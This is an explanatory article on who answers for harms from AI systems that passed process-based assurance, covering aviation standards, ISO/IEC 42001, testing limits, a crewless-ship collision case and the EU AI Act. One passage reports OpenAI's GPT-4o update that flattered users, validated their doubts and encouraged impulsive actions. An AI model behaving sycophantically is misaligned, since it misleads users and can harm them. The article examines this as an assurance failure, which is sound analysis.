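# Who is accountable for failures of AI systems that passed process-based assurance

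## What process-based assurance checks, and what being accountable means

Process-based assurance gives confidence in a system by checking that its developer completed a prescribed development process and met the stated requirements. Engineers refined the method over decades in aviation, rail and other fields where a software error can kill people, and companies and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). The assessor mostly examines the *assurance record*, which consists of the requirements, test results, reviews, approvals and certificates that the process produces. A system can pass and still injure someone, because its requirements may be wrong or incomplete. Who should be held accountable for the injury depends on what the assessment established and on what being accountable means.

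### Requirements, verification and validation

Assurance in general means grounds for confidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, describes it as confidence that a system, within its defined scope and throughout its life, will do its intended job without introducing unacceptable risks. The description excludes only unacceptable risks because nobody can establish that a system is free of risk. A named person or body, the *risk owner*, must accept the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place (the *residual risk*) and answer for accepting it. In the same framework, a system counts as assured only when the relevant stakeholders have accepted its *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Those stakeholders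 may later have to explain why they accepted it.

Assessors work with individual requirements. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by certification specialists from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other firms, defines a requirement as an identifiable element of a function's specification that engineers can validate, and against which they can verify an implementation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives two examples for a self-driving car. The car shall position itself in the appropriate lane for a coming turn, and it shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The first requirement describes what the car is for, while the second protects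 other people as the car does it and sets a limit that testers can check by measurement.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, meet the real need. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells an old example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in which a program could pass verification but fail validation. The program controlled a chemical reactor and was required to keep all "controlled variables" unchanged when something went wrong. Something went wrong moments after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The system engineers had meant process variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, including the valve setting, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.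 A tester who shared the programmers' reading would have passed the program. Only someone who asked the engineers what the requirement was for could have caught the mistake.

Shaw, a software engineering researcher, thinks this kind of gap is hard to close because much of the knowledge needed to make software fit for its purpose is never written down. This is a problem for any form of assurance, but especially for one that starts from written requirements.

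### Two ways to certify

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as an outside body's written assurance that a product, process or service meets stated requirements. Delseny and colleagues distinguish two types. In *process-based* certification, the developer completes a predefined development process, and its completion is the assurance that the product complies. In *property-based* certification, the developer demonstrates that the finished product has predefined properties, and this demonstration is the assurance. The two can be combined. Most standards in use when Delseny and colleagues wrote were process-based.

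In process-based assurance, the assessor infers how reliable software is from how it was developed, because nobody can test complex software in every situation it might meet. The assessor checks whether the developer worked with enough discipline to make serious errors unlikely. Disciplined work does make them less likely, but checking for it does not directly measure how often the product will fail. The certificate is therefore reliable only to the extent that the developer's discipline predicts how the product will perform.

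Testing the product instead of checking how it was developed requires someone to decide which properties to test. Delseny and colleagues note that it is difficult to prove that a chosen set of properties covers everything certification is meant to achieve, and that in 2021 there was no consensus on an acceptable set. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been trying since 2016 to reduce the list to three "overarching properties": the intended functions are correct and complete, the implementation is correct with respect to them, and any part of the implementation not required by those functions has no unacceptable effect on safety. Tambon and colleagues found the scheme harder to enforce than a conventional standard because it lacked a clear checklist.

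A more recent proposal, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), is narrower. A regulator sets an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and a range of disturbances to the system's inputs, ε. The developer uses statistical tools to verify that the system stays within δ across that range. The paper applies the method to an automatic emergency braking system and obtains a certificate with a defined scope and a trigger for re-certification. Unlike a process obligation, this method sets a test that the product itself can fail. It does not settle questions of bias and explainability, as the paper acknowledges, and the regulator still has to choose δ.

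### What an assessor looks at: DO-178C

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software on board aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means, "but not the only means", of complying with the airworthiness rules for software. The European regulator gives it the same status.

A safety analysis of the aircraft first determines what would happen if a given function failed. The result sets the software's level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels involve more demanding assurance. For each stage of the work, the guidance sets objectives, suggests activities that can satisfy them, and describes the evidence that they have been satisfied. The developer should meet every objective for the assigned level and produce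 the "life cycle data" that demonstrates it.

Much of that evidence concerns links between documents. The standard requires traceability in both directions between requirements and code so that, as Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), the developer can justify each line of code as implementing some requirement. A line without that justification is a finding against the developer even if it is harmless. Tests must also cover the code's logic, including the individual conditions in each decision. Reviewers can ask for any of this material. An older edition of the FAA's guidance for reviewers divides their examination into stages, with the planning review before the development review.

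The FAA may also choose not to take part in the liaison between developer and regulator. The developer can then treat the liaison objectives as satisfied once it has produced the specified data. Either way, the circular makes the applicant responsible for performing the planned activities and producing the evidence.

Machine learning fits this scheme badly because a trained model's behaviour comes from data, and its code is largely numerical weights that no engineer can trace back to particular requirements. Delseny and colleagues add that standards such as DO-178C were not written with data collection and model training in mind, although these activities determine how the model behaves. An AI developer can therefore follow a disciplined process and still leave its assessor with less to check than a conventional programmer would.

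### A certified organisation is not a certified product

Many AI companies point to a different kind of certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI *management systems*. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs its AI work. Two international standards bodies published the standard jointly for organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services (ISO/IEC, 2023). Its contents list shows that an auditor examines leadership and policy, the assignment of roles, risk assessment and treatment, assessment of the AI system's impact, staff competence, documentation, internal audit, management review and corrective action. Certification is voluntary. A certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

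All of this concerns the organisation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the certificate as evidence of a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the companion standard for the bodies that issue these certificates, requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. It also requires certifiers to carry insurance or an equivalent, and specifies in a note that this cover "is not product liability". Product certification falls under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although assessors can reuse the management-system certificate to avoid repeating work.

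Khlaaf warned in 2023, when ISO/IEC 42001 was still a draft, that people conflate managing an organisation's risks with assessing a system's risks, which is only one component of that management. The certificate still has some bearing on accountability. According to the standard's introduction, conforming organisations can generate evidence of their "responsibility and accountability" for their role with AI systems. The value of that evidence depends on which kind of responsibility is in dispute.

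### Four senses of responsibility

*Accountability* means being required to explain one's conduct to others and to bear consequences if it fell short. People often use "responsible" to mean the same thing, but the word has other meanings, and people shift between them when they argue about AI accidents. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate four senses of responsibility in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

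| Sense | What it means for an actor and an outcome | Necessary condition of |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The actor was a cause of the outcome | Legal liability; moral attributability |
| Role responsibility | The actor's role carries tasks, legal duties or moral duties | Legal liability (legal duty); moral accountability (moral duty or standard) |
| Legal liability | The law can punish the actor or make it pay compensation | None of the others |
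| Moral responsibility: attributability | The outcome came from the actor's voluntary and informed conduct | Moral accountability |
| Moral responsibility: accountability | The actor deserves blame for the outcome | None of the others |

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort brain scans by urgency, and the tool ranks a patient's stroke as routine. *Causal* responsibility is easy to incur in such a case. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The developer's choice of training data, the hospital's decision to install the tool, and the radiologist's decision to read the scans in the order it gave may each pass that test, even if none of them did anything wrong.

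*Role* responsibility is forward-looking and covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. Telling an engineer to deliver on time fails the last criterion if meeting the deadline means neglecting safety.

*Legal liability* requires more than either of these. Criminal liability generally requires prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Negligence is the main route to compensation in common-law countries. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

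The table simplifies the law in two places, so it is most reliable as a guide to fault-based claims. Porter and colleagues leave strict product liability out of their conditions, and under that doctrine a claimant need not prove that the maker was careless. They also mention vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not careless.

Moral responsibility has two parts, attribution and blame. An outcome is attributable to an actor who helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. It is then fair to ask that actor for reasons. The actor is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people generally expect. Accountability in the everyday sense covers both the demand for reasons and any consequences that follow, such as legal liability.

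An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks. On this account it can have no duties and bear no liability or blame, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. The search therefore has to lead back to people and institutions, chiefly these:

- The *developer* builds the system or puts it on the market. EU law uses the word "provider".
- The *purchaser* chooses the system, and can write requirements and the division of risk into the contract.
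- The *deployer* puts the system to use. A hospital is often purchaser and deployer at once, while a defence ministry may buy what a distant unit will use.
- The *operator* runs or supervises the system, or acts on its output, at the time.
- The *assessor* checks the assurance record, whether as auditor, certifier or regulator.

Suppose the stroke tool's developer completed every step its standard prescribed. The developer is still a cause of what happened to the patient. It has performed the tasks the standard required, and the assurance record is good evidence of that. But liability in negligence and moral blame both depend on whether the developer met its duty of care and the standard others could expect of it, and completing a list of tasks settles this only if the list was adequate. Porter and colleagues allow for the case in which nobody had assigned the duty that mattered. The same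 reasoning applies to the hospital that relied on the certificate, the radiologist who relied on the hospital, and the assessor who found the record in order. When all of them followed the process and harm occurred anyway, which of these senses of responsibility still applies, and to whom?

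## How a system can meet its requirements and still cause harm

When an AI system completes an assurance process and still causes harm, who should answer for it depends on how the harm came about. This commonly happens in six ways, each starting with a decision someone made, often long before the accident.

### A wrong or missing requirement

The programmers in Leveson's reactor example misread a requirement, but in other cases nobody wrote the requirement at all. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states, and gives three causes. The system's surroundings are too varied and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex and may change as it runs, and it takes over decisions that people used to make, including some that need interpretation or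 ethical judgement. For example, a human driver can judge how much water on a road is too much without anyone having to specify it.

On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to an impassable flooded stretch of a Texas road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The fault described there is in the car's response to the water, not in its detection of it. If Waymo's requirement was to slow down at standing water, the car met it, but the requirement lacked a rule for when to stop.

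A developer can also state an intention and then fail to test for it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed the company's own review. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before release measured it. Those tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

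This was an internal review, but an outside assessor using the same tests would have passed the model too. The testers' reports matter for accountability because blame depends partly on what an actor could have foreseen. A developer that sets aside an informal warning because the formal results look good has a weaker excuse than one that received no warning. OpenAI accepted that launching was "the wrong call".

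### A requirement that cannot be traced into a learned model

Even a correct requirement can become impossible to trace once a developer implements it through machine learning. Two-way tracing between requirements and code, familiar from DO-178C, passes through high-level software requirements, which state what the software must do, and low-level ones, which state how it will do it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, the links often break at the low level with machine learning, because nobody writes down how the software will produce the behaviour. The directive warns that it is then difficult to ensure that the software has met the requirements passed to it.

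Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why the links break. A model may have millions of parameters, and different inputs activate different subsets of them, so an engineer cannot isolate what one parameter contributes. Some models also build intermediate representations of the data that people cannot interpret.

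Burton and colleagues argue that the semantic gap remains when a system learns from examples, because the developer no longer has to write a full specification but must instead show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They illustrate the difficulty with two successive video frames that look the same to a person. In the first, the model gives an 83% probability that part of the picture contains a pedestrian. In the second, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign.

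Where a high-level requirement does not break down into low-level ones, the ministry requires the project to demonstrate instead that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's *intent*. The high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed. The project must also analyse the hazards that using AI introduces and pass any new ones up to the system-level safety process. The directive recommends, but does not require, that this analysis include the ways data can fail. It also recommends that each requirement state how the project will demonstrate it and what performance is acceptable in testing and in use.

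These steps make the assurance record more informative, but they do not restore traceability. Assessors must still judge whether the data and algorithm together meet the intent, and two competent assessors could disagree. The directive acknowledges that using AI this way increases risk, and says major and higher-risk systems need a recorded and agreed argument for using AI instead of another approach. After an accident, that record shows who agreed to give up traceability and what they expected in return.

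### Why testing alone cannot make up for lost traceability

Testing the finished system, even for a long time, is not an adequate alternative for the most dangerous functions, as Bloomfield and Rushby show in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025). If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about even. One way to derive this is to treat every constant failure rate as equally plausible before the test. The chance of a further *t* hours without failure is then *n*/(*n* + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *n* and one in eleven when *t* is 10*n*.

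In aviation, a catastrophic failure must be unlikely to happen even once in the combined service life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this to about one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft, and the safety record supports their decisions. They can do so because they have evidence beyond the test results. Engineers examine the design and construction closely enough to justify a prior belief that the system contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if they are 95% confident of this, *n* hours without failure make it likely that the system will run for about another 10*n* hours without failing.

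The calculation uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. Bayesian methods start from a prior probability distribution and update it with evidence, but an assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a conservative version in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses whichever distribution compatible with that belief gives the most pessimistic answer. In the aircraft case, either the engineers are right that there are no faults, or there are faults but, given *n* hours without a failure, they are unlikely to cause failures often.

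The tenfold gain also allows assurance to proceed in stages. In its first year a new system has few copies in service, so its owner might need confidence for only 100,000 hours, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. Experience from the first year then supports confidence in the second, and so on. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethically sound if the risk is tolerable from the start.

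They do not think developers can obtain this prior confidence for learned components. It comes from understanding why a design works in all circumstances, but a learned component is trained on a limited set of examples. Developers hope that a model which handles those examples will handle similar ones, but they have no strong way to guarantee it. Researchers had begun to link learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but in 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby judged this "some way from the understanding required for assurance". Without this confidence, the assessor is back to roughly even odds.

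They prefer to place little trust in the learned part and surround it with conventional software that engineers can assure. A drone that flies under AI control can carry an ordinary navigation system that takes over if the drone leaves its permitted airspace. This is harder for a car, because software that checks for pedestrians has to detect them, and doing that well currently requires machine learning.

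Others try to assure the learned component directly. Durand and colleagues, who worked on autonomous aircraft at the company Xwing, treat the model as a black box and estimate its probability of failure across the operating domain. A separate team runs the certification test on data the developers never see. In their illustrative hazard analysis, a model that detects runways is allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches, because conventional systems monitor its output and it does not steer the aircraft. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) also sets requirements for the learned component, for example that the box a model draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person.

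The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. A developer can plausibly collect evidence for a failure rate of one in 10,000 approaches, especially with simulation. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves accept that statistically valid testing may be enough where only modest confidence is necessary, though they add that the usual ways of benchmarking AI do not meet that standard. The remaining dispute is about whether test data can represent real use. Durand and colleagues require the developer to list the operating conditions exhaustively, with their expected proportions. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can characterise those proportions perfectly for something as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Measuring the failure rate directly looks defensible for a runway camera, but much less convincing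 for a car in a city.

### Use outside the operating domain

Test results apply to the conditions in which the developer collected them. If a deployer uses a driving system meant for motorways on city streets, the system is outside its operating domain, and the assurance record no longer supports that use.

Less obviously, the conditions may stay the same but occur more or less often. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with the same software. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the paper's conservative Bayesian inference, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure can replace only about 120 in summer. This example moves from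 harder conditions to easier ones, and an assessor going from summer to winter would have much less reason to assume that the new conditions were no worse.

The deployer usually decides where to use a system, but can respect its limits only if the developer has described them in terms that people can apply. A self-driving car must also recognise when it is leaving its domain, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this ability needs separate assurance.

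Changing the operating domain can also shift responsibility. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reported that Waymo tightened its weather-related operating limits after the incident while its engineers worked on a permanent software fix. Avoiding floods then depended more on where cars were sent and less on how they responded to water. Waymo remains responsible either way because it both develops and runs its cars. If the developer and deployer were separate companies, a small change to the developer's manual could shift much of the responsibility to the deployer.

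### Components that work separately but interact badly

Bloomfield and Rushby note that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that all meet their requirements. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave a milder example. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. But the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to worsen congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but a test of a single car would not reveal the delays that occur when many cars ask at once.

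Improvements can also cause harm when combined. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

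*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) argues that current methods miss such hazards because they examine the data, the model and the user separately. It adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique from safety engineering. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For each control action, the analyst asks whether giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could create a hazard, as when a waiting car gets a late answer. The diagram includes managers and regulators as well as software, so it can link a possible harm to the people able to prevent it. The analysis still depends on where someone draws the system's boundary, and a boundary around one car would leave out the backlog.

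### Change after approval

An assessor approves a particular version of a system, and a later update can introduce a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. The affected software begins with the release of 20 August 2025 and ends before that of 5 November, which suggests that one update introduced the fault and another removed it. Evidence gathered before August would have been about different software. The filing reports no collisions from this behaviour. According to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, Waymo notified the regulator in December of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

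Retraining makes this problem worse, because new examples can alter behaviour the developer did not mean to change. A programmer working on conventional software can at least see which lines have changed. The staged assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby describe also depends on the future resembling the past, so developers need to argue after each update that the earlier evidence still applies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the software fixed in their calculation and left updates for later work.

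The developer normally decides whether to release an update and how much to retest. A deployer shares the decision if it can refuse or delay installation, but many deployers receive updates automatically and may not know anything has changed. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" after its update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle and had not announced in advance.

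### An error rate the requirement allowed

A learned system can also do harm while performing exactly as its requirement permits. Burton sets out the reasoning formally. Ideally, for every input that satisfies the stated assumptions about the environment, the output would satisfy the safety guarantees. Nobody can prove this for a realistic learned system, so the requirement becomes a probability:

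P(guarantees met | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

Here AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability that the system will meet its guarantees. Setting it below 1 means accepting some failures in advance.

Suppose a hospital accepts a classifier at 99% accuracy and uses it on 10,000 brain scans. If its true accuracy is exactly 99%, it will make 100 errors on average, and usually between 80 and 120 if the errors are independent. The classifier meets its requirement despite these errors, so a patient whose stroke it missed cannot show from that error alone that the product fell below its specification.

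The figure also doesn't show which kinds of error the classifier makes. If 100 of the 10,000 scans show a stroke, a classifier that labels every scan "routine" is 99% accurate and misses every stroke. AMLAS therefore suggests separate true-positive and false-positive rates for cancer screening. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records which count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In one of their examples, a safety monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, of which two are unnecessary interventions and two are failures to intervene when it should have.

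Errors may also cluster. A 1% error rate spread evenly over all patients poses a different risk from one concentrated in a single age group. Similarly, a car's errors pose a different risk when they occur in consecutive frames as it approaches a pedestrian than when they are scattered. Burton proposes limiting the distribution of errors as well as their average, for instance by capping the number of successive mistakes.

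A stroke-detection tool that just meets a 99% accuracy requirement will make about 100 errors in 10,000 uses. Whoever set the requirement and decided how often to use the tool accepted those errors. Their choices may be reasonable if the alternative is a tired radiologist who misses more strokes, but they should be able to say what arrangements existed to catch the errors.

### The decision behind each route

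The table lists the party that usually makes each decision, though a contract or regulation can assign the decision to another party. Making a decision does not by itself make a party liable or blameworthy.

| Route to harm | Decision behind it | Party that usually made it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing requirement | What to require, and which hazards to test for | Developer, or the purchaser if it wrote the specification |
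| Requirement that nobody can trace into a learned model | To use machine learning for the function and accept other evidence in place of traceability | Developer, with the risk owner's agreement |
| Use outside the operating domain | To use the system where nobody had shown it to work | Deployer, or the operator at the time; the developer if it described the limits poorly |
| Components that interact badly | How to combine the parts, and where to draw the boundary of the safety analysis | Whoever integrated the parts, usually the developer or deployer |
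| Change after approval | To release or install an update, and how much to retest | Developer; also the deployer if it could refuse the update |
| Error rate that the requirement allowed | What rate and kinds of error to tolerate, and how widely to use the system | Risk owner for the tolerated errors; deployer for the extent of use |

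## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and operators

Once investigators know which decision led to a harm, they still have to establish whether the party that made it had a duty to decide differently. That depends on how laws, contracts and job descriptions divided the work beforehand. Porter and colleagues at the University of York have developed a method for examining such divisions, which they demonstrate on a fictitious collision at sea.

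### A crewless ship hits a crewed one

An operator on shore is controlling an uncrewed cargo ship as it travels between two ports. The ship can also steer itself where regulators have approved this. The operator sees that the ship is going to hit a crewed vessel, but the connection drops before the operator can send a command. The ship detects the loss and switches to autonomous operation, so avoiding the collision is now up to its AI system.

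That system combines data from cameras, lidar, radar and echo-sounders, and a neural network classifies the obstacles. The developer trained the network to work even when data from one source is poor. But it is raining heavily, salt covers the camera lenses, and nobody has maintained the cameras properly, so the images are worse than the network can handle. It fails to classify the other vessel in time, and the ship holds its course. The other crew expect the ship to follow the international collision rules. Their tracking equipment shows the ship's position, course and speed but not its intentions, and by the time they realise it won't turn, they can't get out of the way. Several of them die.

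Porter and colleagues start by drawing two causal chains that meet at the collision. In one, the connection fails and the operator sends no command. In the other, nobody maintains the cameras, the ship's manufacturer has judged the collision-avoidance system safe to install, the system fails to classify the obstacle, and the ship takes no evasive action. The diagram does not rank these causes, and the manufacturer's judgement, perhaps made years earlier, appears alongside the failure seconds before impact. Assurance processes exist to support that kind of judgement, and an inquiry into only the last few minutes would miss it.

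They then add the duties of each party's role, and assume that six parties had legal duties to prevent some part of what happened.

| Party | Duty at issue |
|---|---|
| Communications provider | To supply suitable equipment and keep the service running |
| Remote operator | To steer clear of other vessels |
| Ship's owner | To inspect and maintain the cameras |
| Ship's manufacturer | To install the cameras correctly, explain how to maintain them, and approve the collision-avoidance system only if it is safe |
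| Sensor manufacturer | To allow for regular exposure to salt water |
| Developer of the collision-avoidance system | To allow for the conditions it could foresee at sea |

In a civil case, a lawyer for the sailors' families would check each party's conduct against the conditions for negligence. Tracing the network's failure to a particular person or company could be extremely complicated. Porter and colleagues therefore think a claimant may prefer to sue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, because that claim is much easier to establish. In their example, a claim succeeds against the ship's manufacturer, either in negligence or under product liability legislation. Who pays may depend as much on what the claimant can prove as on who contributed most to the collision.

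Prosecutors could also bring charges. Under UK merchant shipping regulations, the owner or anyone responsible for the ship's conduct can be guilty of an offence if the ship breaks the collision rules, whatever their state of mind. They have a defence if they can show that they "took all reasonable precautions", and a company that had completed an assurance process would presumably offer its records of that process as evidence.

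Moral responsibility depends on control and foresight. The operator could not send a command over a dead connection, so the operator is not responsible for failing to send one. If the operator could have raised an alarm and didn't, the operator might still deserve blame. The owner could have maintained the cameras and probably could have foreseen the danger of neglecting them.

The manufacturer's case is harder to judge. It could have refused to approve the system, unless somebody there was acting under duress. It also had reason to know that no such system classifies every obstacle correctly. Porter and colleagues leave open whether it should have foreseen that this weakness could lead to a fatal collision, and when engineers have done enough to make an inherently uncertain system safe. If the collision-avoidance system had passed its assurance process, most of the argument about the manufacturer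 would concern those two questions.

### Four tests of a fair duty

An actor can fail in a duty that nobody should have given them. The four criteria that Porter and colleagues set for a role can serve as tests of whether a duty is appropriate:

- **Is it clear?** A duty to "look after the cameras" leaves the owner to guess how much salt is too much. A schedule for cleaning the lenses does not.
- **Does it suit the context?** The task should match the conditions in which the system will work, with the most effort going into the most harmful risks. Cleaning lenses matters more on a ship that may have to steer itself than on one with a lookout.
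- **Is it achievable?** Porter and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect someone to take over a self-driving car instantaneously.
- **Is it free of conflict with the person's other duties?** A captain or manager whose contract penalises late deliveries has a reason to skip the cleaning.

A duty that fails these tests can still be binding, since a contract or statute may demand something unreasonable. The tests are therefore most useful before the system goes into service, while someone can still rewrite the duty or provide more support. After an accident, they can help show that a person had no real chance of acting differently.

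### Mapping duties in advance

A common way to record duties is a *responsibility assignment matrix*, a grid with tasks along one side and people or organisations along the other. In the version called RACI, each cell shows whether a party does the task, answers for it, advises on it or is only told about it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) begins its outside assessment with a matrix of responsibilities. The matrix covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities, at every stage from the first case for building the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor interviews these groups to find out whether they met their responsibilities, and compares the work with a rubric of good practice. The researchers tried the framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing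 assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that it was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. They did not test whether the matrix would help settle responsibility after an accident, but it does give investigators a record of who was supposed to do what.

A matrix can have an entry in every cell and still divide the work badly. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking each duty against a set of prompts, a technique that safety engineers already use to look for hazards. Reviewers ask whether the task might be missing, incomplete, incorrect, too early or too late, and whether two parties might duplicate it or interfere with each other. They also ask whether whoever holds the task is unsuitable or has too much to do.

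Ryan and colleagues apply this to a tool they are developing for people with type 2 diabetes. It predicts for clinicians whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related condition or a serious event, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. Unknown staff at many clinics compiled the training data over many years. If the data include too few patients from some groups, the developer cannot easily correct the resulting bias. The tool also cannot be tested exhaustively, because it has no formal specification of how it should behave. The clinician is free to reject any prediction. Unless somebody finds another safeguard, the clinician is therefore also responsible for catching errors that originated in the training data, which looks like an overloaded duty.

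The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. AI makes this worse because a developer may rely on other organisations' data, open-source software, cloud services and bought-in components. Porter and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty in their ship example by assuming that one manufacturer produced the whole ship and that the collision-avoidance system arrived as a complete package. They do not consider the developer's own suppliers, and they omit regulators and certifiers from the diagrams. These simplifications are reasonable for a demonstration, but a real inquiry would have to include those parties.

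Thompson proposed creating bodies with a duty of oversight and assigning conflicting duties to different organisations. Legislators have added a simpler remedy by making a single party responsible for the whole product, whoever supplied the parts.

### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives this position to the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

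Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that rank emergency calls by urgency. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and write instructions for its use. It must also take the system through a conformity assessment before release and monitor it afterwards. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

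This follows the ordinary division of control, since the provider decides how the system works and the deployer decides how to use it. Article 25 deals with deployers that take over part of the provider's position. An ambulance service that buys a system for ranking calls and uses it as instructed remains a deployer. It becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

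- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently in this case
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

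The company that built the system then stops being the provider of that version. Without such a rule, a deployer could rebuild a product and leave the original company responsible for the result.

But the rule can discourage useful changes. If the ambulance service retrains its system on local calls to cope better with the regional dialect, it may have made a substantial modification and taken on all of a provider's duties. The easiest way to avoid those duties is to remain a deployer by leaving a poorly fitting system unchanged, although the Act still requires deployers to monitor the system and act on risks.

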